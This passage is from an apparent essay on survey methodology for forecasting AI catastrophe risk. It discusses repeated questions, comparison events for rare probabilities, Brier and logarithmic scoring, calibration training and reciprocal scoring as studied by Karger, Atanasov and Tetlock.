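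Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer to let forecasters choose their own cut-off points instead of using bins chosen by the researcher. For example, forecasters might give the number of deaths from some cause that they think has less than a 25%, 1% or 0.1% chance of occurring. This avoids suggesting an answer, but it again asks people to produce a quantity for a given probability, which leads to overly narrow ranges according to the naïve sampling model. The only way to settle which problem is worse for questions about AI is to try both methods on questions whose answers will soon be known.

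### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question shows how much of an answer is random error. Suppose we ask the forecaster with the calibrated private credences again about the 140 questions for which she wrote 90%. If her new errors are independent of her old ones, her answers will average 82% on the 80 questions that she privately puts at 90% and 50% on the 60 that she puts at 50%, or about 68% overall. If she instead wrote 90% almost every time, while the events still happened only 73% of the time, random error could not explain the gap and she would be overconfident.

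The second survey should come late enough for people to forget their answers and early enough that little has happened in between. LEAP's nine-month gap between its questions on the importance of AI was too long, given how quickly AI was changing, and a few weeks would be better. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* used a similar design. Participants took five surveys, and the last repeated the questions from the first in the opposite format, so each person answered both in probabilities and in quantities. This design could show whether individual AI researchers expect HLMI earlier when they name a year than when they give a probability, or whether the gap in ESPAI comes from a minority.

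### Comparison events for small probabilities

Most people never need to distinguish between one in 10,000 and one in a million. Karger thinks that examples of rare events could help them. To demonstrate, he asked Rodriguez during his interview for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. Karger told her that the figure for lightning was around one in 300,000, and she reasoned that stings were probably more common and changed her answer to one in 70,000. The right answer was about one in 50,000, so one comparison reduced her error from a factor of at least 20 to 1.4.

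One lucky case is weak evidence, but it shows that comparison events don't always lower people's answers, although they appeared to in the public survey. To test whether the events help, researchers could ask about rare causes of death with known frequencies and give some participants much rarer comparison events than others. If people mostly copy the scale, their answers will rise and fall with the frequency of the events they see. If the events help, both groups' answers will move closer to the true frequencies.

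The Forecasting Research Institute has begun an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, to test ways of asking about unlikely events. In September 2024 Karger said that, among the first few hundred participants, some ways of asking had produced more accurate forecasts than others. He gave no figures and warned that the result might not hold up. At that time, FRI had not yet tried comparison events with superforecasters or experts, so we don't know whether using them would change the XPT's estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

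Even if such methods work for lightning, they may not work for AI catastrophes, which have no past frequencies. Karger suggests moving gradually from one kind of question to the other, for example by asking about the risk of death by lightning in 50 years. Past frequencies would still be relevant to that question, but technology may have changed the risk by then.

The way forecasters are paid matters as well. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.1%, and a forecaster says 1%. Under the 0-to-2 Brier score, she loses an average of 2 × (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.00016 points, by exaggerating. Under the logarithmic rule she loses about 0.0067 points, roughly 40 times as much. At $100 a point, that is less than two cents under the first rule and 67 cents under the second. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore recommend the logarithmic rule for extreme risks. That rule also gives an infinitely bad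 score to anyone who says 0% about something that happens, which should discourage careless zeros.

### Training, feedback and payment for predicting others

People can learn to be less overconfident when they find out how they did. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, followed thousands of forecasters over three years. On average, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about three percentage points, and training combined with teamwork reduced the gap to about one point. Conditions were favorable because the forecasters chose to take part and their questions were soon settled. The study does not show that the same training would improve forecasts for 2100.

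Forecasters can't be expected to care now about being paid in 2100 for an accurate forecast of extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose reciprocal scoring instead. Organisers divide proven forecasters into two teams and pay each team for predicting the other's median answer. Both teams learn within days how well they did. If neither team knows what the other thinks, its best strategy should be to work out the right answer and assume that the other team will do the same.

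Karger described a trial of the idea in which 1,500 members of the public forecast events that would soon be settled. A third were not paid for accuracy, a third were paid according to what happened, and a third were paid for predicting what a group of superforecasters would say. The unpaid group did worst, and the two paid groups were about equally accurate. So paying people to predict good forecasters' answers can apparently replace paying them to predict the events themselves, at least for short-term questions. The result also supports the suspicion that some errors in unpaid surveys come from lack of effort.

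The method depends on whose opinions people have to predict. Karger notes that people asked to guess how a random passer-by in New York would answer a difficult question might just say 50%. Two expert teams that agree may both be making the same mistake.

Reciprocal scoring can hide disagreement. Someone who privately puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 20%, but expects the other team's median to be 1%, scores best by writing 1%. If everyone on both teams does this, the forecasts will converge even though nobody has changed their mind. The XPT's organisers avoided this by asking participants for their own forecasts as well as their predictions of others' forecasts.
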